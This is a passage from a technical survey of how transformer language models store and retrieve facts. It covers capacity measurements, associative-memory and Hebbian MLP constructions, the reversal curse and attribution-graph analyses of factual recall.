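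When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter, almost regardless of width and depth. With 100 appearances, the best stored a little over 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not change the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Useless text in the training data reduced capacity much more. When it made up seven eighths of the tokens and each fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text limited the drop to a factor of 2.

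Allen-Zhu and Li also removed every MLP layer from some models. With 1,000 appearances per fact, these models reached about the same 2 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances, removing the MLP layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. So attention can store facts too, and a model's total capacity doesn't show that its MLP layers hold them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which leave nothing to generalize from. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding its training data. This saving grew with the size of the dataset until it leveled off at an average of 3.8 bits per parameter for models with 32-bit weights and 3.5 for models with 16-bit weights. On ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorized less as they learned general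 patterns.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* ran a similar experiment on another family of small transformers and found a much lower figure. The last column applies each result to the million facts above.

| Study | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 10 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appeared 1,000 times | About 2 | 5 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appeared 100 times | About 1 | 10 million |
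| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 | 2.8 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | Random data | About 0.8 | 12.5 million |

In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but capacity per parameter varied more than fourfold. Part of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. A model can recite a random string in its original order, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that the model could produce from a name in many different wordings.

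### Many facts in one matrix

To reach even 1 bit per weight, a model has to use the same weights for many facts. The simplest way to do this is a linear associative memory, the idea behind ROME. Nichani and colleagues give every subject *x* a random vector *e* of length 1 and every answer a random vector *u*, and add up one outer product per fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the answer for subject *x*. Multiplying *W* by the Space Needle's vector gives the vector for "Seattle", plus a small amount of every other answer's vector, depending on how much the vector for that answer's subject overlaps with the Space Needle's.

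In the worked example for ROME, two dimensions could hold only two keys without interference, because each key had to produce an exact output. In a language model, the right answer only has to score highest, so a matrix can store far more facts. Suppose a matrix stores 100,000 facts, each with a different subject and answer, using vectors of 4,096 dimensions. That is about 24 times as many facts as dimensions. The right answer scores about 1, while the wrong answers' scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the highest of them is typically around 0.35. Nichani and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of facts can grow with the number of weights, which is the square of the dimension.

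This proof requires every subject to have a different answer. With a million subjects and only a thousand answers, the interference from subjects that share an answer adds up. The standard deviation rises to about 0.55, and the highest wrong score usually exceeds the right one.

An MLP can reduce this interference because its nonlinear function can shrink small overlaps. If it cubes each overlap, a perfect match stays at 1, but an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP's capacity also grows almost in proportion to its number of weights, so adding neurons adds capacity even if the embeddings stay the same size.

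They then studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and produce the answer. They proved that it can do this in two ways. In the first, attention adds the subject and relation vectors together, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. The second uses no MLP. The attention heads map the subject to all of its answers and the relation to all of its possible answers, and the right answer scores highest because it is in both sets. This is essentially the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues described in Pythia-2.8b. In experiments, trained models could make up for fewer MLP weights with more attention weights, and the number of facts they stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights.

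### Building an MLP from a list of facts

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, construct a gated MLP that stores a given list of facts without any training. A Hebbian memory is a matrix like *W* above, which stores pairs by adding up their outer products. Their MLP does the same with transformed keys. Let *k* be the vector for a subject and *v* the vector for its answer. They fill two matrices, *A* and *G*, with random numbers, and define the neuron activations and output weights as

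$$\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx), \qquad B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For an input *q*, the MLP outputs *B*φ(*q*), which is a sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by the dot product of φ(*k*) and φ(*q*). With enough neurons, this weight is close to the square of the dot product of *k* and *q*.

Suppose the vectors for the Space Needle and the Willis Tower have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, as in the worked example for ROME. Given the Space Needle's vector, a linear memory returns "Seattle" with a weight of 1 and "Chicago" with a weight of 0.6. The constructed MLP reduces the weight of "Chicago" to about 0.36.

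The neurons' input weights are random, so no neuron is specific to the Space Needle. Each neuron responds to almost every subject to some degree, and its value vector is a weighted sum of all the answers. The facts exist only in the combined output of many neurons, so examining the neurons one by one would not reveal them, even though a two-line procedure constructs the neurons.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, given enough varied examples and a correction for correlations between neurons. Like the key-value equation, this result holds even for an MLP with random weights, so it is not evidence that trained MLPs learn facts this way.

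### How close the construction comes to the limit

The important quantity in their proofs is the decoding margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one. With *m* neurons, *d* dimensions and *F* facts whose vectors point evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for some constant *C*. The 1 comes from the right answer, and the other term from interference. To keep the margin positive, *md* has to grow in proportion to *F* log *F*, and *md* is proportional to the number of weights. This matches the growth rate of the counting limit.

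The constant factors are less impressive. The best version of the construction, which chooses *A* and *G* by least squares instead of at random, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same facts. The MLP that Nichani and colleagues constructed needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as this version. The proof also assumes exact weights. With limited precision, the total number of bits exceeds the limit by a logarithmic factor.

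Embeddings in real language models don't point evenly in all directions, and Garcia and colleagues claim that their construction handles this too. Their general result multiplies the required number of weights by the square of a penalty *p*:

$$md \propto p^2\, F\log F, \qquad p = \frac{c_{\text{keys}}\; c_{\text{values}}\; a}{s}$$

The two *c* terms measure how crowded the keys and the values are. The term *a* measures whether the facts a query activates by mistake also have the answers that are easiest to confuse, and *s* measures how strong the correct signal is. If *p* is 3, the MLP needs nine times as many weights. The formula closely matched the measured margins when the researchers varied the crowding. But the growth rate remains optimal only if the penalty doesn't increase with the number of facts. The researchers leave the effect of real language models' embeddings on trained MLPs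 to future work.

### Whether a transformer can use the constructed MLP

Inside a transformer, attention supplies the MLP's input, which is never exactly the stored key. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on sequences that contain one subject among meaningless tokens and end in a query token. They inserted MLPs trained by gradient descent into a transformer block. Some of these MLPs retrieved every fact correctly from exact keys, but the block still made mistakes unless the MLP's margin was well above zero.

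Their blog post, Garcia, Liu and colleagues, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, gives the tolerable error in the input as roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{F\log F}}$$

For 100,000 facts and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.06 for keys of length 1, up to a constant factor. The tolerable amount of noise falls as the number of facts grows.

They then froze their constructed MLPs, put them into one-layer transformers and trained the other weights on the task. The transformers learned to use the MLPs, and the best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as a frozen MLP trained by gradient descent. In the group's earlier experiments, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and fix some of the attention matrices, because otherwise the transformer could bypass the MLP or store the facts in its attention weights.

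Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, also gave a one-layer transformer an MLP with built-in facts. The prompt listed two subjects with their answers, such as people and their birthplaces, and then a third subject. The model had to work out the relation and look up the third answer. Eight training sequences were often enough to teach the attention layer to do this. The attention patterns were similar when the MLP had instead learned its facts by training.

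Garcia and colleagues edited facts about books and their authors by replacing a transformer's entire MLP with one that stored the revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, this scored 0.999 on a combined measure of edit success, paraphrases and unedited facts, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. The comparison favors replacement because that method starts with a complete list of the facts in the MLP, which nobody has for a pretrained model. Still, the experiment shows that this transformer stored the facts in its MLP, since replacing the MLP changed them.

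### Facts in the embeddings

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, kept a trained MLP, changed the facts, and found that the MLP still worked. They let the model learn its embeddings, whereas Nichani and colleagues fixed them at random values.

Learned embeddings can hold the answers themselves. Suppose the Space Needle's embedding is (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two numbers are a code for Seattle and the last two are a code for 1962. The relation "located in" adds 1 to the first two numbers and "opened in" adds 1 to the last two. Four neurons then each subtract 1 and replace negative results with 0:

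| Question | Sum of embedding and relation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle, located in | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0), Seattle |
| Space Needle, opened in | (1, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 1), 1962 |

The same four neurons work for any landmark, so they contain no facts about the Space Needle. A code for one of *N* possible answers needs about log *N* numbers, and a subject with *R* relations needs *R* such codes. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding dimension and an MLP width proportional to *R* log *N* are enough.

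This doesn't break the counting limit, because every subject has its own embedding. One of their models memorized 16 relations for 4,096 subjects with 128-dimensional embeddings. Those facts amount to about 690,000 bits. The embedding table has about 524,000 numbers, so storing all the facts there would take about 1.3 bits per number, which is within the range of the capacity measurements even without counting the rest of the model.

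With embeddings frozen at random values, the same task needed 512 dimensions. In a separate experiment with eight relations, the researchers varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With trainable embeddings, the smallest dimension that worked grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings and a fixed MLP width, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects, because the facts had to fit into the other weights.

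### Keeping the MLP and changing the facts

Ravfogel and colleagues next tested whether the trained models used this mechanism. For each relation, they could fit a linear map that read the answer from a subject's embedding, including for subjects not used in the fitting. When they changed an embedding so that the map for one relation gave a different answer, the model's answer for that relation changed too, and its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same.

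They then froze the model and drew a new random answer for every subject and relation. They used the linear maps to calculate new subject embeddings that encoded these answers. The frozen MLP gave the new answers with what they call substantial accuracy.

An MLP that worked as a key-value memory for these facts would fail this test. Its keys would match particular combinations of subject and relation, and its value vectors would supply the old answers. New subject embeddings would either not match the old keys or bring back the old answers. The new answers were random, so the MLP couldn't have stored them during training. It must have learned to select the answer the embedding held for a given relation.

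The key-value equation describes this MLP, as it does every MLP. This MLP's neurons respond to a relation together with part of an answer's code, and they write that part to the output. But the key-value pairs they store are steps in selecting an answer, not facts. The accuracy wasn't perfect, so the MLP may also have learned some things specific to the old facts.

Fact-storing MLPs can become useful again when a question takes several steps. To answer "Who is the mother of this person's wife?" in one pass, a model with 16 relations would need either embeddings with room for 256 two-step answers per person or MLP layers that store the facts and look up one step at a time. If the model writes the wife's name first, it can use her embedding for the second step, so the simpler mechanism is enough.

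### From small models to large ones

Large language models have no single embedding for "Space Needle", because the name consists of several tokens. Some layers have to combine the tokens and supply the attributes, and the geometric account doesn't explain how. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the attributes may build up in intermediate layers rather than in an embedding. Early MLP layers could then work as an associative memory that writes many attributes at the last token, "le", and later layers could select one of them. This would fit both subject enrichment and the relations that affine maps can decode.

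Their evidence for this in pretrained models is correlational. They trained an affine map for each relation to predict the answer's output vector from the subject's last token. On Wikipedia facts that three Llama and Qwen models had learned, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the network. These results show that the attributes are present, but not which weights supplied them.

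The mistakes of overloaded models could be a better test. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the embeddings too small for the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 39% in models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy. If a large model's errors about obscure people were mostly of the same kind, such as giving a person's actual employer when asked for their birthplace, that would suggest the model retrieves the attributes together and then fails to select the right one.

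The capacity figures are also hard to apply to large models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain. But their largest models had 500 million parameters, and their main experiments used only useful text in which every fact appeared equally often. Their results with useless text suggest that a model from an ordinary training run may store much less.

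In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active on each token, as one would expect if the facts are spread across the experts. Estimates of a model's size from its accuracy can be off by a factor of three in either direction. The results also don't show how many bits each parameter stores, because the test covers only a small sample of what each model knows.

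## Facts stored in one direction and the reversal curse

The accounts of storage so far all lead from a subject to an object. A model may also need to go the other way, from Seattle to the Space Needle, and the simplest kind of memory can't do that. Let *k* be the vector for the Space Needle and *v* the vector for Seattle, both of length 1. An outer product stores the fact:

$$W = v\,k^{\top}$$

Multiplying this matrix by each of the two vectors gives

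$$Wk = v\,(k\cdot k) = v, \qquad Wv = v\,(k\cdot v) \approx 0$$

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so the vector for Seattle produces an output with less than 2% of the strength. That output also points along *v*, so it weakly represents Seattle, not the Space Needle. The transposed matrix would retrieve the Space Needle, because it turns *v* into *k*. But a transformer multiplies by transposed weight matrices only in training, to pass error signals back through the layers, and never when it answers a prompt.

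A neuron also stores a fact in only one direction. If its key responds to the Space Needle and its value vector adds "Seattle", a prompt that mentions only Seattle barely activates it. Answering the reverse question requires a second entry, *kv*ᵀ. In the training rule that Irie and colleagues wrote out, each step adds the error signal for the predicted word times the input that came before it, so the second entry comes from text in which the model has to predict "Space Needle" after reading "Seattle". The geometric account has the same problem, because it places the code for Seattle in the Space Needle's own embedding, which a prompt about Seattle doesn't supply as an input.

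This is also why ROME's edits work in only one direction. ROME adds a rank-one term whose row comes from the subject's key, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris has little effect on prompts that name only Paris. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents this one-way lookup as the mechanism behind failures to reverse facts in autoregressive models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. But the argument establishes a direction only for a single entry. A network could hold entries for both directions or reach the Space Needle by another route, and only experiments can show whether it does.

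### Asking trained models reversed questions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their example, a model trained on "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" can't automatically answer who the ninth Chancellor was, and it gives Scholz's name no higher a probability than a random name.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes a test of the reversal curse that used invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote their names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. For one group of celebrities, every sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For the other group, the description came first. The groups did not overlap, and each description fitted only one person. After fine-tuning on these sentences, a model given the second half of a sentence was no more likely to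 produce the first half than random words.

Pairing names and descriptions at random prevents the model from using anything it learned before fine-tuning. Using both orders guards against the possibility that names are harder to produce than descriptions. Comparing the right answer's probability with that of random words is a stricter check than counting right answers, because it would detect a weak reverse association even if the right answer was never the model's top choice.

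Berglund and colleagues' test on real people was less controlled. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Most parents of celebrities are also obscure, so the model may have failed partly because it didn't recognize the parent's name.

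Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both problems by returning to their invented people, whose biographies always began with the person's name. They fine-tuned models to identify half of the people from their attributes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, which had been enough for ordinary questions, didn't help, and neither did larger models or 50 times as many people. Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name.

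The order of facts in the training text mattered even when the question named the person. If the biographies always mentioned the employer before the employer's city, the model could give the two in that order almost perfectly but did much worse when it had to give the city first. A model could also recall a complete birth date but fail to give the year alone, because the year had always followed the month and day. Recall therefore depends on having the same words before the answer as in training, not only on whether the question names the subject or the object.

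Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the preceding one only 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and then recall the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so the training text had covered both lookups, from verse to number and from number to verse.

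### Word order and the meaning of relations

A model could also fail to reverse a fact because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues separated this cause from the effect of word order in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families. For most families, the text stated both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for the test families it stated only one.

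Suppose a model has read only that A is the father of B. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, as in the training text. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the text but reverses the order. With suitable training, models answered over 95% of questions that kept the order correctly, but did far worse on those that reversed it.

Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they have no separate inverse for a model to learn. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order causes most of the failure. Their text came from templates and covered few relations, and they didn't measure the gap between the two orders in a pretrained model.

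If this account is right, a model can learn what "father" and "son" mean for any family, while the link between two particular people stays attached to the name that came first. Knowing how the two words relate then doesn't help the model answer the reversed question, because it needs the first person's name to apply that rule and the question doesn't supply it.

The obvious remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. Models trained this way answered reversed questions far better than models given standard training with the same amount of computation. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare in a collection of any size.

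### A remedy without reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim that a model can learn to reverse facts without being trained on the reversed versions. Their theory concerns a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, in which a single matrix turns the name and relation in a question into scores for the answers. Many matrices fit the same training facts, and the paper builds on an earlier result that gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

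A simplified case with one couple shows why this matters. Let the columns stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the rows for the name in the answer, in the same order. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower left entry to 1. The upper right entry, *x*, links Bob back to Alice, and no training example constrains it. The nuclear norm is

$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* = 1 + |x|$$

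It is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model learns nothing about the way back. Now add sentences that only repeat a name, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge. They set both diagonal entries to 1, and for *x* up to 1 the norm becomes

$$\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_* = \sqrt{(x-1)^2 + 4}$$

The norm falls until *x* = 1 and then rises as 1 + *x*, so it is smallest at *x* = 1, which is the reverse link. Bob's name now raises the scores of both Alice and Bob, so the relation has to determine which one the model picks. It can do this in the full theorem because Ma and colleagues define the vector for "wife" as the negative of the vector for "husband", so the model doesn't have to learn that the two relations are inverses.

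They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly paired couples. With forward facts alone, it answered almost none of the reversed questions. With the identity bridge, it answered about half, but only after they rephrased the bridge as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. With the plain version, it never learned the reverse and often answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, probably because copying the name in the question was easier. Accuracy also fell sharply with name length, from nearly 100% for names of one token to about 50% for two and 10% for three.

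The theorem suggests that the architecture can store the reverse link, but that nothing in ordinary training leads the model to learn it. The forward and reverse links are separate entries of one matrix, which in this model belongs to the attention layer. The result therefore can't establish whether MLP layers in a large model would gain the reverse link in the same way.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

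Masked models learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so training on "A is B" sometimes requires them to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, whose training involves filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. The paper's proposed fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

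Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Filling in the blank in "___ is B" teaches the model to predict A when B stands to the right. A reversed question puts B to the left, and nothing in the objective itself guarantees that the lesson carries over. Their explanation splits B's contribution to the score of A into two factors. If the blank is at position *i* and B is at position *j*, the contribution is

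$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

*Y* with subscripts *A* and *B* measures how strongly B supports A, and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. Many current models use position encodings that affect only the attention weights. In a one-layer model of this kind, *Y* is the same whether the blank comes before or after B, so training on one order strengthens it for both. The reverse answer may still be weaker because α can differ between the two orders.

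They tested this on one-layer models with ten-token sequences. In each sequence, a lowercase letter came before its matching capital, among filler tokens. The models had to recover the lowercase letter whichever order the pair was in. An autoregressive model, which reads from left to right, had to predict the second letter of each pair.

| Model | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 99.8% | 0% |
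| Masked, positions added to the token vectors | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, positions rotate the attention vectors (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, positions add a distance penalty to attention scores (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The ordering fits the theory, because adding position to the token vectors makes the stored evidence depend on position, while ALiBi makes the simplest change to the attention scores. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, fine-tuning on forward facts also raised the probability of the correct reversed answer, but it stayed below that of the forward answer.

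Each entry in a masked model therefore still has a direction. The support that A gives to B and the support that B gives to A are separate numbers, and masked training strengthens both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B. Autoregressive training on "A is B" strengthens only the support that A gives to B.

He et al. found that LLaDA still does badly on many reversed questions. They trained it on 1,513 statements such as "A's parent is B" and then on questions in the form "A's parent is whom?".

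| Question | What it asks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B, from A | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B, from A | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | A, from B | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | A, from B | 46.7% |

The model scores lowest on the second question even though it goes in the trained direction, so much of the loss must come from the change in wording rather than direction. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer one phrasing very well without teaching it to use the fact in others. He and colleagues hid whole names at once and added some reversed data, but accuracy on the two reversed questions rose only to 26.3% and 49.8%.

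Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that masked training is a general solution. In their experiments, BERT-style models had trouble even with forward questions, because they tended to link the parts of a company's name to each other instead of to the person who worked there.

### Whether the reverse fact is present but hard to retrieve

Large current models show a much smaller gap on facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the passage leading up to it. Direct questions asked for whichever of a fact's two names or values came later in the passage, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first show?" is direct, and asking which band played its first show at the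 Boardwalk club is reverse.

Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had encoded and 74% of reverse ones. Every other model except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse on reverse questions. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two entities in both directions and that the only problem is retrieving the answer.

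But a multiple-choice question can be answered using only the forward fact. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start from Oasis and check whether its first show was at the Boardwalk. A model that stores facts in only one direction could therefore still answer these questions correctly.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning helps a model find a fact it already holds. A model could also suggest several bands and check each one in the forward direction. This would depend on encoding too, so comparing encoded and unencoded facts doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

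If the reversal curse is purely a retrieval failure, editing the weights that store a fact should change the model's answers in both directions. If the model instead answers reverse questions by checking candidates, the fact can be stored in one direction only, under the subject's name. Wikipedia facts are poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities because other pages may have stated the same fact in the other order.

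### Whether a cured model holds one fact or two

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions might store the fact once and retrieve it from either end, or it might store it separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested these possibilities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and on some test facts in the forward direction only. With standard training, the models still scored close to 0% on the reversed test questions.

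Masked training worked much better, reaching 86.4% on the invented celebrities. Another method also worked much better, reaching 45%. It shows an autoregressive model a copy of the text with words hidden, then trains it on the full text. The two figures come from different models (BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B), so they don't show which method is better.

When the researchers never hid the first name, which is the answer to the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% in every test where they could apply this restriction. This fits the direction argument, because training then never adds an entry that ends in that name. It doesn't contradict the identity bridge, since those sentences also train the model to answer "Alice", though never to a question that names Bob.

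Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP neurons' activations at the point where the model gives its answer. For 20 facts, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They also subtracted the reverse's activations from the fact's, did the same with a different fact in place of the reverse, and tested whether a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of difference apart. For the autoregressive model with hidden words, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. For the masked model, it failed mainly when the other fact had the same first name. They conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

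The activations are weaker evidence than the hiding experiment. One question ends in "Daphne Barrington" and the other in the title of her film, so the neurons that write the answers should differ even if the network uses the same fact for both questions in earlier layers. The classifier also couldn't have found a nonlinear link between the two.

Editing a cured model with ROME would test this more directly. An experimenter could make Barrington the director of a different film and then ask who directed the original one. If the model still names her, its reverse entry survived the edit. If the answer changes, the two directions share at least some of the weights that ROME altered. The experimenter would also have to edit the answer to the reverse question and check the forward answer, because the two directions could share weights at one layer and not at another.

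## Sparse features and attribution graphs of factual recall

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the two directions of a fact neuron by neuron, which makes sense only if neurons are a good unit for describing what a model computes. The baseball neuron that Google DeepMind found in Pythia also fired on the heading "External Links". If most neurons serve unrelated functions like this, two facts could share a computation without having similar neuron activations. Many researchers therefore analyze models using a larger set of artificial units, each active on far fewer inputs than a neuron is.

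### Features in place of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector using a very wide hidden layer. A penalty during training keeps most of the hidden units at zero on any given input. Researchers call the hidden units features and hope each one responds to a single recognizable thing, such as Michael Jordan or baseball.

An autoencoder describes the vector that an MLP layer has produced, but not how the layer produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing one feature back to earlier ones gives unmanageably large circuits. They propose the transcoder, which reads an MLP layer's input *x* and learns to predict the layer's output:

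$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The transcoder has the same form as the MLP layer. Each feature has a key vector (its row of the first matrix) and a value vector (its column of the second). But the transcoder is much wider than the layer, and only a few of its features are active at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 22%. They also replaced all the MLP layers of a smaller 18-layer model with a transcoder. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts,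 all of which the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

### How to compute an edge

An attribution graph describes one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors. To make the links between nodes linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the layer normalization scales at the values they had on that prompt. The transcoder already replaces the nonlinear part of the MLP layers. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is then

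$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is its linear effect on the target's input. If the source is at position *j* and the target at a later position *i*, the path through a single attention head contributes

$$A_{ij}^{h}\,(d_s W_{OV}^{h}) \cdot e_t$$

to *w*. Here *d* is the source's value vector, *e* is the target's key vector and *A* is the frozen attention weight. The full *w* adds up all such paths, including those that pass through several heads and those that stay in the residual stream.

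Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a linear effect of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has weight 2. If a "state" feature contributes 1.2 and everything else contributes 0.3, the input to the "Texas" feature is 3.5. The feature outputs this value if it exceeds a learned threshold and zero otherwise. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that these direct effects are exact only if the attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen.

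The error nodes hold the difference between each MLP layer's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. Including them makes the graph's totals match the model's activations. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error node can't be traced further back.

The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behavior by about a fifth. Researchers then group the remaining features with similar roles by hand.

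### One fact about Michael Jordan

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% probability. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the attribution graph for this prompt. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". This closely resembles the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues.

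Suppressing the features for either "sport" or the name had a large effect on the score of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features. This supports two parallel paths, but the test was partly biased toward this result because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed during the interventions, so suppressing "sport" could not change how strongly any head attended to the name.

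The dictionary spread the lookup of the name over a group of features, not all of them specific to Jordan. A feature in layer 1 already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", but the group also includes features for other celebrities and a mixed feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a prompt that needs two facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

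In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and the features that promote capitals both activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the real model by setting the activations of one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the ones that promote capitals, and the model named other states' capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

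They then built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and used it to find features for California. When they turned off the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger activations.

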